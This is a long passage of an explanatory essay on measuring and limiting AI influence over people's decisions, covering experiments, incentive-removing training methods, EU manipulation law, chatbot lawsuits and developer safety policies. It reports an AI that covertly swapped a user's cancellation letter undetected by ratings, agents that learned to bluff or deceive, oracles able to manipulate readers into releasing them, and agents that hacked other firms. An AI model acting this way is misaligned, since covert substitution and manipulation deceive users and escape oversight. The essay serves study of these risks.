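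In the managers' case, the fact that they follow the AI's advice on 90% of requests is therefore weak evidence of its influence. If the AI mostly recommends approving requests that managers would have approved anyway, its effect could be close to zero. If managers would have made the recommended decision only half the time without the advice, its effect is 40 percentage points. The company can measure the effect only by withholding the advice from a random share of requests.

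### Choosing what to measure

*When History Overrides Intent*, the experiment with the substituted cancellation letter, also tested an AI that resisted openly. Before drafting anything, this AI reminded people of their own main reason for the investment they now wanted to cancel. All the AI's replies were scripted.

| Outcome | AI complied | AI resisted, citing the person's reasons | AI substituted a different letter |
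|---|---|---|---|
| Sent any letter | 88.3% | 46.8% | 86.7% |
| Sent the cancellation they had asked for | 88.3% | 46.8% | 11.7% |
| Said at the end that they wanted to suspend, not cancel | 43.3% | 64.5% | 70.0% |

The resisting AI had the larger effect on whether people completed the task, while the substituting AI had the larger effect on whether they carried out their decision. The two had similar effects on what people wanted afterwards (21 and 27 points). A company that tracks only completed tasks would detect the resisting AI, which argues openly, but miss the substituting AI, which swaps the letter.

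Asking users would not have revealed the substituting AI's influence either. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how much the AI had tried to change their minds, people rated the substituting AI 2.37, about the same as the 2.57 given to the AI that complied. The versions that openly questioned the decision or asked permission to advise scored between 3.90 and 4.60. Of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

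Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap in their stock-ranking experiment. Participants who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, and many more of them changed their rankings. But their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence, correctness and overall quality showed no detectable change. User ratings are easy to collect, and most developers have them, but in these experiments they did not reflect most of the effect on people's decisions.

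### The noise floor

People change their minds even when an experimenter gives them no reason to. In the letter experiment, 26 of the 60 people whose AI simply complied had moved from cancelling to suspending by the end, although they had signed a statement that they were withdrawing. If we compared people only with their starting state, the compliant AI would seem to have reversed 43% of decisions just by doing what they asked. The substituting AI's 70% looks less dramatic next to that 43%. The variation in results when nothing relevant has changed is called the noise floor, and an effect has to exceed it before anyone can attribute it to the AI.

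Wording is another source of noise. Two replies with the same content can lead to different decisions because one opens with the costs or uses a friendlier tone. Suppose the company from the earlier examples writes five versions of the tested reply with the same content, shows each to thousands of managers, and gets approval shares of 54%, 57%, 58%, 60% and 61%. The average is 58% and the standard deviation is about 2.7 points. Two such replies would typically differ by about 4 points, and sometimes by almost 8. The 2-point gap between the tested reply and the typical assistant is well within that range. The 2-point limit on each new release is too, so a release would often pass or be blocked because of its phrasing.

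The company can reduce this noise by testing several wordings of both the reply and the baseline answer. With five of each, the typical difference due to wording alone falls from about 4 points to under 2. A baseline without any AI has no wording to vary, so only the reply adds this noise. Developers who use language models to stand in for people in such tests need the same check, because rephrasing a prompt can change a model's answer.

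Two of the experiments on people give a rough idea of how much an AI's style matters, because they varied it separately from the content of the replies. Both measured a much larger effect from content. Cheng and colleagues wrote their replies in both a warm, human-like tone and a neutral, machine-like one. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise, while changing the verdict moved their sense of being right by 2 points out of 7. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, matching the AI's manner to the participant's personality did not reliably change their ranking, while tailoring the arguments did. Neither study tested small changes in emphasis or in the order of the facts, which could matter more for a manager reading a list of costs and benefits.

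## Training that takes influence out of the reward

An influence penalty trains a system to keep people's decisions close to the baseline, and the experiments on people show how uncertain any estimate of that baseline would be. Some researchers have therefore tried removing the reward for influence instead of adding a penalty. A system trained this way may still change people's minds, but it earns no extra reward for doing so and loses none when people change their minds for other reasons.

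### Scoring an article as if the reader had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call some parts of the world "delicate". A person's political beliefs are delicate because it is hard to write a reward for having the right ones, and a system that sets out to change them can easily do harm. A path-specific objective gives an action no credit for rewards it earns by changing a delicate part. The designer picks a default action as the baseline, estimates the state it would have left the person in, and scores every possible action as if the person were in that state.

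Suppose a recommender can show a reader an ordinary article or an inflammatory one, and earns reward for her engagement now and in a later session. The inflammatory article engages her a little less at first but makes her angrier, which makes her more engaged later. The default action is to show the ordinary article.

| Article | Reward now | Later reward from the actual reader | Usual score | Later reward from the reader as the default leaves her | Path-specific score |
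|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | **1.0** |
| Inflammatory | 0.4 | 0.9 | **1.3** | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The usual score favours the inflammatory article. The path-specific score favours the ordinary one, because it gives no credit for the reader's anger.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram, in which a system has an incentive to control something if arrows lead from its action through that thing to its reward. Their method removes the arrows into the delicate state before calculating the reward, which removes the incentive to control that state.

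They tested the idea on a small puzzle where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. With ordinary training, the best policy is to push. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation treats the person as still on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short route.

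An adviser trained like this would respond when a manager changed her mind and would have no reason to prevent it. But it could still benefit from influencing her by accident. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the short route. Like a single-step baseline, the objective leaves earlier effects in place.

### When the default action matters

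Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the person's state under the default. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how such states usually develop, or use the state as it is now. In each case the estimate must not depend on the action the system is choosing, or the system regains a reason to influence the person.

In the two-article example, the choice of default doesn't change which article scores higher. If the default were to show the inflammatory article, both articles would get a later reward of 0.9, and the ordinary one would still score higher, 1.4 to 1.3.

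The rule against gaining computing power through others can work the same way. Suppose the AI will earn 0.5 later if the managers reject the request and 0.9 if they approve it. Ordinary training would reward it for persuading them to approve. With a path-specific objective, the expected later reward is 0.5 + 0.4b for every reply, where b is the approval rate under the default, so the AI has no reason to push the managers either way. Neither this objective nor the plain-difference penalty requires the developer to know b, but the penalty rewards the AI for talking managers out of approving.

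The default does matter when an action has other effects whose value depends on the person's state. Suppose the recommender has to choose one publisher for both sessions.

| Publisher | Reward now | Later reward from a calm reader | Later reward from an angry reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Inflammatory | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the default would leave the reader calm, the ordinary publisher scores higher, 1.0 to 0.7. If the default would leave her angry, perhaps because the developer chose last year's recommender as the trusted policy, the inflammatory publisher scores higher, 1.3 to 0.7, so inflammatory content counts as serving her well.

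### Influence without a motive

An AI trained without an incentive to influence people can still influence them. Of the three drafts for the managers, the reply under test has the highest task reward, so a path-specific objective selects it, and 58% of managers still approve after reading it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. Users' tastes were not stable in their own simulation of a recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy, but tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were random. An accurate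 recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens those tastes whether or not it is rewarded for doing so.

Developers also can't measure most path-specific effects by experiment. An article may change the reader and also attract more users to the site. The later rewards those users bring directly should count, but any rewards that come from their influence on the reader should not. An experiment can assign articles at random, but it can't combine the site as it would develop after one article with the reader as she would develop after another. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify such effects. A developer can calculate them in a simulation, but the score's accuracy then depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

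Cutting the path through a person's mind also removes the reward for useful influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player is weak 10% of the time and can bluff by defending when it would rather retreat. Its opponent attacks only players that retreat. The player learned to bluff under ordinary training but was honest when trained with a path-specific objective. In the other game, the player sees a hidden number and usually earns a reward when its partner bets on that number. It can earn a reward only by influencing its partner, so it learned nothing with the path-specific objective. A tutor would have the same problem if its reward were the pupil's test score and the designer treated the pupil's knowledge as delicate.

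Sahbane and colleagues did better in the second game with a "shield", which checks each improved policy for deception and keeps the previous safe policy if the new one fails. The shield found the best honest policy in both games. However, it needs a safe policy to start from, and that policy is another baseline. It also checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

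Another way to remove the motive is to ignore later rewards. In the method *MONA* (2025) analyses, an action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which can take later effects into account. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The method needs no default action, but the agent still has an incentive to control the approval and the state immediately after its action. If the managers are both the AI's audience and its overseers, the AI still gains by winning them over.

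### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A forecaster can have a motive to influence people even if it only answers questions, because people may act on a forecast in ways that make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an extreme case in which an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions, has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody sees.

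Suppose an investor asks the oracle what profit a company will make next quarter. The oracle writes down a number, o. A random draw then decides, with a small probability, to hide it. In a hidden round nobody reads the number. An automatic system waits for the true profit, F, and gives the oracle a score such as −(F − o)², which on average is highest when o is the expected profit. In any other round, the oracle is off and has received a reward of zero before the investor reads the number. The reward is therefore

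R = I × S(F, o),

where S is the score and I is 1 in hidden rounds and 0 otherwise. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because rounds with readers pay nothing and rounds that pay have no readers. The oracle does best by giving the profit it would expect if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a diagram in which no arrow leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

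In this design, the AI's answer is itself the no-output baseline. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. When people saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where nobody saw the forecast, but not in the others. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, a fully trained network predicts 6. If people see that forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The answer is therefore a poor forecast of what happens when people see it, but a researcher can subtract it from the actual profit to measure the forecast's influence, which here is 7.8 − 6 = 1.8.

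In hidden rounds, people have to actually take the action the question is about, without seeing the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must give the treatment in hidden rounds and record the result. Managers who ask whether extra computing capacity would pay off would sometimes have to buy it in hidden rounds. Hidden rounds also need to be common enough to learn from. If one round in a hundred is hidden, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scores.

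*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) replaces the hidden rounds with a calculation. Its oracle learns a model of the world from observation and chooses answers as if people always saw a blank screen. No answers have to be hidden, but the baseline is only the model's estimate of how people behave in a situation that may rarely or never occur.

People also react to getting no answer. If the investor asks a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden, the first oracle's best answer is the profit expected after the investor reads the second oracle's answer, so the baseline again includes an AI's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after a hidden round, but that rule would be hard to enforce among managers who have several assistants open. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* acknowledges a similar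 problem if people in its imagined world routinely turn to another oracle. Random hiding does have one advantage over an ordinary refusal, since people who know about the draw can't infer anything about their question from a blank screen.

### Training on a fixed set of records

Bengio and colleagues, whose guardrail compares answering with abstaining, propose what they call consequence-invariant training for the predictor. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records to match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from those records and a broad set of starting assumptions. Developers may never reward, penalize or select a version of the predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its answers. This rules out training on users' approval. It would also prevent a company from releasing two versions and keeping the one that users return to more often.

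The predictor may still learn to forecast what its answers will cause. Developers may also include observations made after release in the records for a later training run, as long as they treat those observations like any other evidence.

Bengio and colleagues formalise the requirement using symmetry. Roughly, if the starting assumptions treat two futures alike, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a line, and the published forecast sets the odds. Any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance, so forecasting a 70% chance of a step to the right makes that chance 70%. A forecaster could therefore push the point towards position 5 by always giving a 75% chance of a step in that direction, and every forecast would be accurate.

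A predictor that respects the symmetry can't do this. If it gives a 75% chance of a step to the right at position 3, it must give a 75% chance of a step to the left at position −3. It could still drive the point towards 0, because that movement is symmetric. The predictor is neutral only relative to the starting assumptions, so they become a kind of baseline. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection the condition gives outside such examples. Approving and rejecting a request for computing power, for instance, are not mirror images.

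### Forecasts that change their own outcome

For the company that would make 6 without a published forecast, publishing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, and publishing 7.8 leads to 8.88. Bengio and colleagues deal with such cases by treating publication as an action. The predictor learns to answer the question "what will the profit be if the system publishes q?", which has one right answer for each q, in this case 4.2 + 0.6q. Separate code then looks for a forecast that remains true after publication:

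q = 4.2 + 0.6q, so q = 10.5.

The predictor gets no training signal from this search, so its reward does not depend on which number the code publishes. Sometimes several forecasts would remain true if published, or none would. The code must then choose by criteria that people have written down and audited, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm or how close the forecast comes to remaining true.

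Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because once someone reads it, the answer describes a situation that didn't occur. Heitzig notes that economists proved in the 1950s that a public forecast can remain true after it is announced. But when forecasts take their readers into account, more than one forecast can be correct. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that forecast come true, though at 80% a small disturbance would push the outcome away from the forecast. Whoever chooses among the three therefore influences the startup's chance of success.

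Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a range of probabilities, using a rule fixed in advance. In the simplest case, where a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, the range starts at the probability of success if the oracle refuses to answer. It ends at the forecast people would settle on if they started from that probability and kept asking the oracle for a new forecast that accounted for the last one. For the company, this rule would give a range from 6, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 10.5.

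If the founder's startup has a 40% chance after a refusal, repeated forecasts fall towards 10%, and she hears "10% to 40%". If it has an 85% chance, they rise towards 90%, and she hears "85% to 90%". The rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but whether the founder hears good or bad news then depends on the no-output baseline. Heitzig's defence is that someone who starts from the baseline would never reach the other forecasts. Heitzig also offers a version that must include every forecast that would remain true. That range runs from 10% to 90%, which favours none of them but tells the founder very little.

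### What the proof covers

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its deployment would exceed A_safe, their limit on added risk compared with constant abstention. Abstention is therefore still a baseline here, although it plays no part in the training signal. The limit is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

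If untrained, randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten thousand at every stage of training.

The proof assumes that C is finite, and the result is useful only if C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a large harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favours those errors. They have not proved either claim, and they say neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

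The theorem also measures danger by what the ideal reasoner would expect, not by what would happen. If the records contain no evidence of a hazard, the reasoner will not foresee it, and a harmful system can count as safe under the theorem. The theorem is also of little use against ordinary influence, which can occur without any error. For example, an accurate account of costs and benefits might raise approval among the managers from 30% to 58%.

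Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a capable predictor would learn to make the world easier to predict. They reply that training would favour this only if it used errors observed after release, which their rules forbid. That is a good answer as long as developers follow the rules from one release to the next, including when choosing which version to keep.

Another objection is that a harmful goal could emerge in the network by accident. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a goal would have to produce a consistent pattern of wrong risk estimates, which they expect to be very rare. They concede that the pattern would be more likely if its errors hardly affected the training score.

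The network might also contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. Their design therefore has the predictor reason in ordinary-language statements and give each one a probability, so that auditors can inspect the steps. They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

Critics may say that a system that only predicts can't compete with one that searches, experiments and adapts. Bengio and colleagues would put those abilities in separate, audited code. They write that training the predictor itself on feedback from its own interactions would take it outside the setting they analysed. Most of today's assistants already fall outside that setting, because developers train them partly on how people rate their answers.

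## Baselines in law and company rules

Laws against manipulation also depend on what a person would have done otherwise. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that manipulate or deceive people. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, deploy or use the system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one "they would not have otherwise taken". The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

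The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission treats lawful persuasion as outside the ban, so the ban would not cover the managers' AI if its reply were accurate, no matter how many approvals the reply added.

A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Its text omits the words about a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, but the Commission interprets "distorting behaviour" the same way in both bans, so a comparison is still necessary.

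### What "otherwise" could mean

Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or the guidelines, and lists three things it could mean: what the person would have decided with no AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with the other information and company available to them.

The Commission's guidelines give some indication of which baseline to use. For manipulative techniques, they refer to decisions people would not normally have made without being subjected to those techniques, which implies a comparison with the same AI without the technique. For deceptive techniques, they refer to behaviour that would not have happened without the interaction with the AI or the deceptive content, which could mean a comparison with no AI at all. The two baselines are often the same. If a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to ask for money, removing the deception leaves no conversation.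 They differ when a mostly useful assistant adds one lie, because removing the lie leaves the rest of its help in place.

Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends a risky investment and falsely tells customers that the offer ends tonight. Of the customers who chat with it, 30% invest, and many lose money they can't afford to lose. This figure and the other percentages in the table are invented.

| Comparison | Share who would invest | Effect of the chatbot, in points | Share of its investors who would not otherwise have invested |
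|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 10% | +20 | 67% |
| Same chatbot without the false deadline | 28% | +2 | 7% |
| The bank's salespeople | 35% | −5 | 0% |

(The last column assumes that the chatbot put nobody off investing who would otherwise have done so. For the salespeople that can't be true, so the figure there is only the lowest possible value.)

The system changed most of its investors' decisions compared with no chatbot, few compared with the same chatbot without the lie, and possibly none compared with the salespeople.

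The verdict can also go the other way. Suppose an advertisement has already convinced 40% of customers to invest. An honest chatbot would explain the risks and reduce this to 15%, but the chatbot with the false deadline reduces it only to 30%. That chatbot protects people compared with no chatbot, but its lie accounts for half of the investments compared with the honest version.

Comparing a person's decision with the one they would have made without the technique fits the wording of Article 5 best, because the technique has to cause the decision. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, since the bans carry the highest fines. This baseline encourages a company to remove manipulative techniques and leaves it free to persuade honestly. A no-AI baseline would encourage the company to keep chatbots away from any decision that can go badly. A comparison with salespeople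 would permit any deception already common in sales.

A technique is harder to remove when it works over months. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent through human-like cues. Deleting one affectionate message would change almost nothing, so a single-step baseline would show hardly any effect. The Commission counts cumulative effects when it assesses how serious a harm is, and does not require harm such as addiction-like behaviour to appear by any particular time. Both points favour comparing the whole relationship with one in which the app never used the cues.

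### The average consumer

The Commission draws on EU consumer law for the meaning of distorted behaviour. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, *Directive 2005/29/EC* (European Union, 2005), a practice can be misleading if it leads, or probably would lead, the average consumer into a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The definition of distortion in the text consolidated on 27 September (European Union, 2026) still includes this comparison.

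The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. According to the Commission, the average-consumer test is not statistical, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of consumers changed their minds. Courts judge how such a person would typically react, with help from behavioural research. An authority has to show that the practice was likely to change a decision, not that it actually did. Even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

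The test is easier to meet when more choices count as decisions. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that a transactional decision is any decision directly related to whether to buy a product. A chatbot that gets someone to open an application form could therefore distort a decision even if the person never signs.

For the AI Act, the Commission adapts the test to an average member of the group that a system targets. Where manipulation is so personalised that an average is hard to assess, authorities may look at specific individuals. The difference matters for the false deadline because a cautious customer would ring the bank to check, while a recently bereaved one might not. A company that tests its chatbot only on typical customers could pass the test based on an average member and fail the one based on specific individuals.

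Both versions rest on a judgement about how people should be expected to decide, so regulators don't have to run an experiment for every case. But two authorities assessing the same chatbot can imagine different average people and reach different verdicts. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

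The guidelines also limit which effects count. If a user becomes depressed for private reasons that the provider couldn't know about, the resulting change in behaviour is not attributed to the system. A system that only incidentally manipulates people, or that invents facts by accident, may also fall outside the ban if its provider took proper precautions. The ban can still apply when the provider intended no harm, as in the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise they would not otherwise have done. These rules encourage providers to test for foreseeable harm, warn users and keep records of both, but don't require them to measure how their systems change decisions.

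### A proposal that partly avoids the comparison

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Applying that test still requires a baseline. But the proposal would also blacklist certain deceptive designs as unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend the list.

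A blacklisted design is illegal even if it changes nobody's decision. If false deadlines were on the list, the bank couldn't defend itself by showing that 28% of customers would have invested anyway. Companies can follow such a list without estimating anything, though it encourages them to look for tricks not yet listed. A list also suits fixed features like buttons and countdowns better than a chatbot that words every reply afresh. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find many valuable ideas in the proposal but question its scope and coherence. They think its protection of consumers who deal with AI agents needs further study. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

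### Enforcement so far

No authority has yet had to decide what "otherwise" means in a publicly known case. A year after the AI Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. Enforcement is divided among many national bodies. Tappin knew of no major case by mid-2026 and expects the first such cases to shape what counts as manipulation.

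The Act's first serious test concerns hacking by AI agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described it in October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. The outcome may reveal little about how the EU will judge persuasion, because establishing that an agent broke into a computer doesn't require a counterfactual about a user's state of mind.

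### How courts compare

American courts have more practice with such comparisons because people who sue for negligence must show that the defendant's conduct caused their injury. The traditional test, but-for causation, requires that the harm would not have happened without the wrongful conduct. The baseline removes only the wrongful part of what the defendant did. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the accident would have happened at the legal speed, not whether it would have happened if the driver had stayed at home.

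A person suing usually has to show that, more likely than not, the loss would not have happened without the wrongful conduct. For example, an investor might lose money after a bank's chatbot gives a false deadline. If the wrong was the lie, the baseline is the same chatbot without the lie. Only 7% of investors would have decided differently under that baseline, so the claim probably fails unless this investor has better evidence. If the wrong was letting an untested chatbot give financial advice at all, the baseline is no chatbot. In that case 67% would have decided differently, and the claim may succeed. A lawyer who decides which conduct to call wrongful therefore also chooses the baseline.

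But-for causation excuses everyone when either of two causes would have been enough, as with the two assistants that both recommended approval to the managers. California's test avoids this. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the state's supreme court held in Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991) that the test in a negligence case is whether the defendant was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. The two tests usually agree, because California's standard jury instructions do not count conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. They give different results when several causes were each sufficient. Each assistant could then be a substantial factor, and neither company could use the other's product as an excuse.

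When someone claims that a product's design is defective, the baseline is a better version of the same product. In many American states, the injured person must describe a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer one that the company could feasibly have made. California gives claimants more than one route, but the feasibility of a safer design still matters when a jury weighs a product's risks against its benefits. For the bank, the baseline would be a chatbot that can't mention a deadline unless the bank's records contain one.

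This comparison encourages companies to adopt safeguards that others have shown to work, since a rival's working safeguard is good evidence of what was feasible. It could also make a company reluctant to build and test a safer version that it doesn't intend to release. It applies to chatbots only if courts treat them as products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* points out that a California court held Amazon strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery because of Amazon's part in distributing physical goods, not because of its software.

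These tests mostly concern harm from what a chatbot did. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so a company faces less legal risk from an unhelpful refusal than from a harmful answer, even when refusing is dangerous, as in the overdose case.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The clearest dispute over a baseline is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family when he talked about his mental health. The implied baseline is a teenager who still confided in the people close to him.

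OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court filing, the company cites Raine's statements to the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before using it, and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The first argument is about his condition before ChatGPT. Earlier risk makes it more plausible that a tragedy could have happened without the chatbot, but does not establish that this one would have. It could also support the opposite conclusion, since someone at high risk may be easier to harm. The second argument is about the chatbot's conduct. Advice to seek help shows that some safeguards worked, but lawyers for a family could reply that a feasible alternative would have ended the conversation or alerted someone. The same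 transcript can therefore support either side, depending on whether the chatbot is compared with no chatbot or with a safer one.

Other cases rest on more specific alternatives. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. His claim depends on when he would otherwise have seen a doctor. OpenAI could respond that he would have waited anyway, or that a web search would have reassured him just as much.

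In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. They argue that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. That argument makes a doctor the baseline, since a doctor would have known her history and could have warned her against stopping. Another possible baseline is a plain refusal, which would have left her without a schedule but would not necessarily have kept her on the medicine.

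Courts have let some of these cases continue without deciding what caused the harm, and at that stage a judge does not have to find that the chatbot caused it. In the earlier suit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit that connects ChatGPT with a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

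In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three new suits in San Francisco against OpenAI, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A count like this can show that the chatbot kept returning to a theme, but not what Mathias would have thought without the chatbot. A jury would have to infer that from the rest of his life.

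### Subtracting what was available anyway

Some safety rules discount a harm if people could have caused it without the AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone create a weapon that kills more than 50 people. As enacted, the law doesn't count a model's output of information towards such a risk if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

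The baseline is a usual source, roughly a web search or a library, and it excludes rival AI systems. If every chatbot begins to explain something dangerous, no developer can cite the others to show that the explanation was already available. This prevents a drift in which each release passes because it is close to the last one. The rule is unclear when people post chatbots' answers on ordinary websites, because the source could count as either a website or a model. The word "form" also matters, because a patient tutor that answers follow-up questions may help much more than scattered papers that contain the same facts. The rule encourages developers to answer freely when textbooks already contain the answer and to compare their models with people who have only the web.

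The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, uses other models as the baseline. A company that signs the code's safety part can reduce certain testing if it shows that its model is at least about as safe as a reference model whose risks it has good grounds to accept. The risks that companies must consider include harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

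Comparing a new model with one already evaluated saves repeated work and gives companies a reason to stay close to a system that evaluators understand. But models with similar benchmark scores may influence users differently, and drift would return if a model that passed by comparison could become the reference for the next one.

### When rivals change the baseline

Companies' own safety policies sometimes allow weaker safeguards if competitors have already released something comparable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.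 Companies revise these policies often, so other versions may differ.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. If another company reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would then be adding little risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

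Both clauses use a typical-system baseline. Their logic is sound for one company at one moment, because withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people if it is already freely available. But two companies that reason this way can each cite the other's system as the baseline. This reasoning favors the company that moves second, and the first may move sooner if it expects others to follow. A second system also adds some risk, since it may reach people the first one didn't or keep working after the first developer fixes its product. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, especially the requirement to stay more protective than the rival, but a company can still lower its standards a long way while staying slightly safer than its least careful competitor.

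Guidelines for individual replies also involve choosing a baseline. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how much its help adds beyond what is freely available. Anthropic also warns that being too cautious carries real risks and that unhelpful answers usually have drawbacks. A refusal is therefore not treated as harmless, unlike under a penalty that sets the effect of refusing to zero. This encourages Claude to answer ordinary medical or legal questions, but the comparison with what is freely available can excuse careless help if Claude overestimates what the user could find alone.

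Anthropic also treats influence as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it. This test does not require an estimate of what the user would have done otherwise. It would flag the AI that swapped the cancellation letter, but not an AI that openly and sincerely gave bad advice. It also relies on the model to judge its own conduct.
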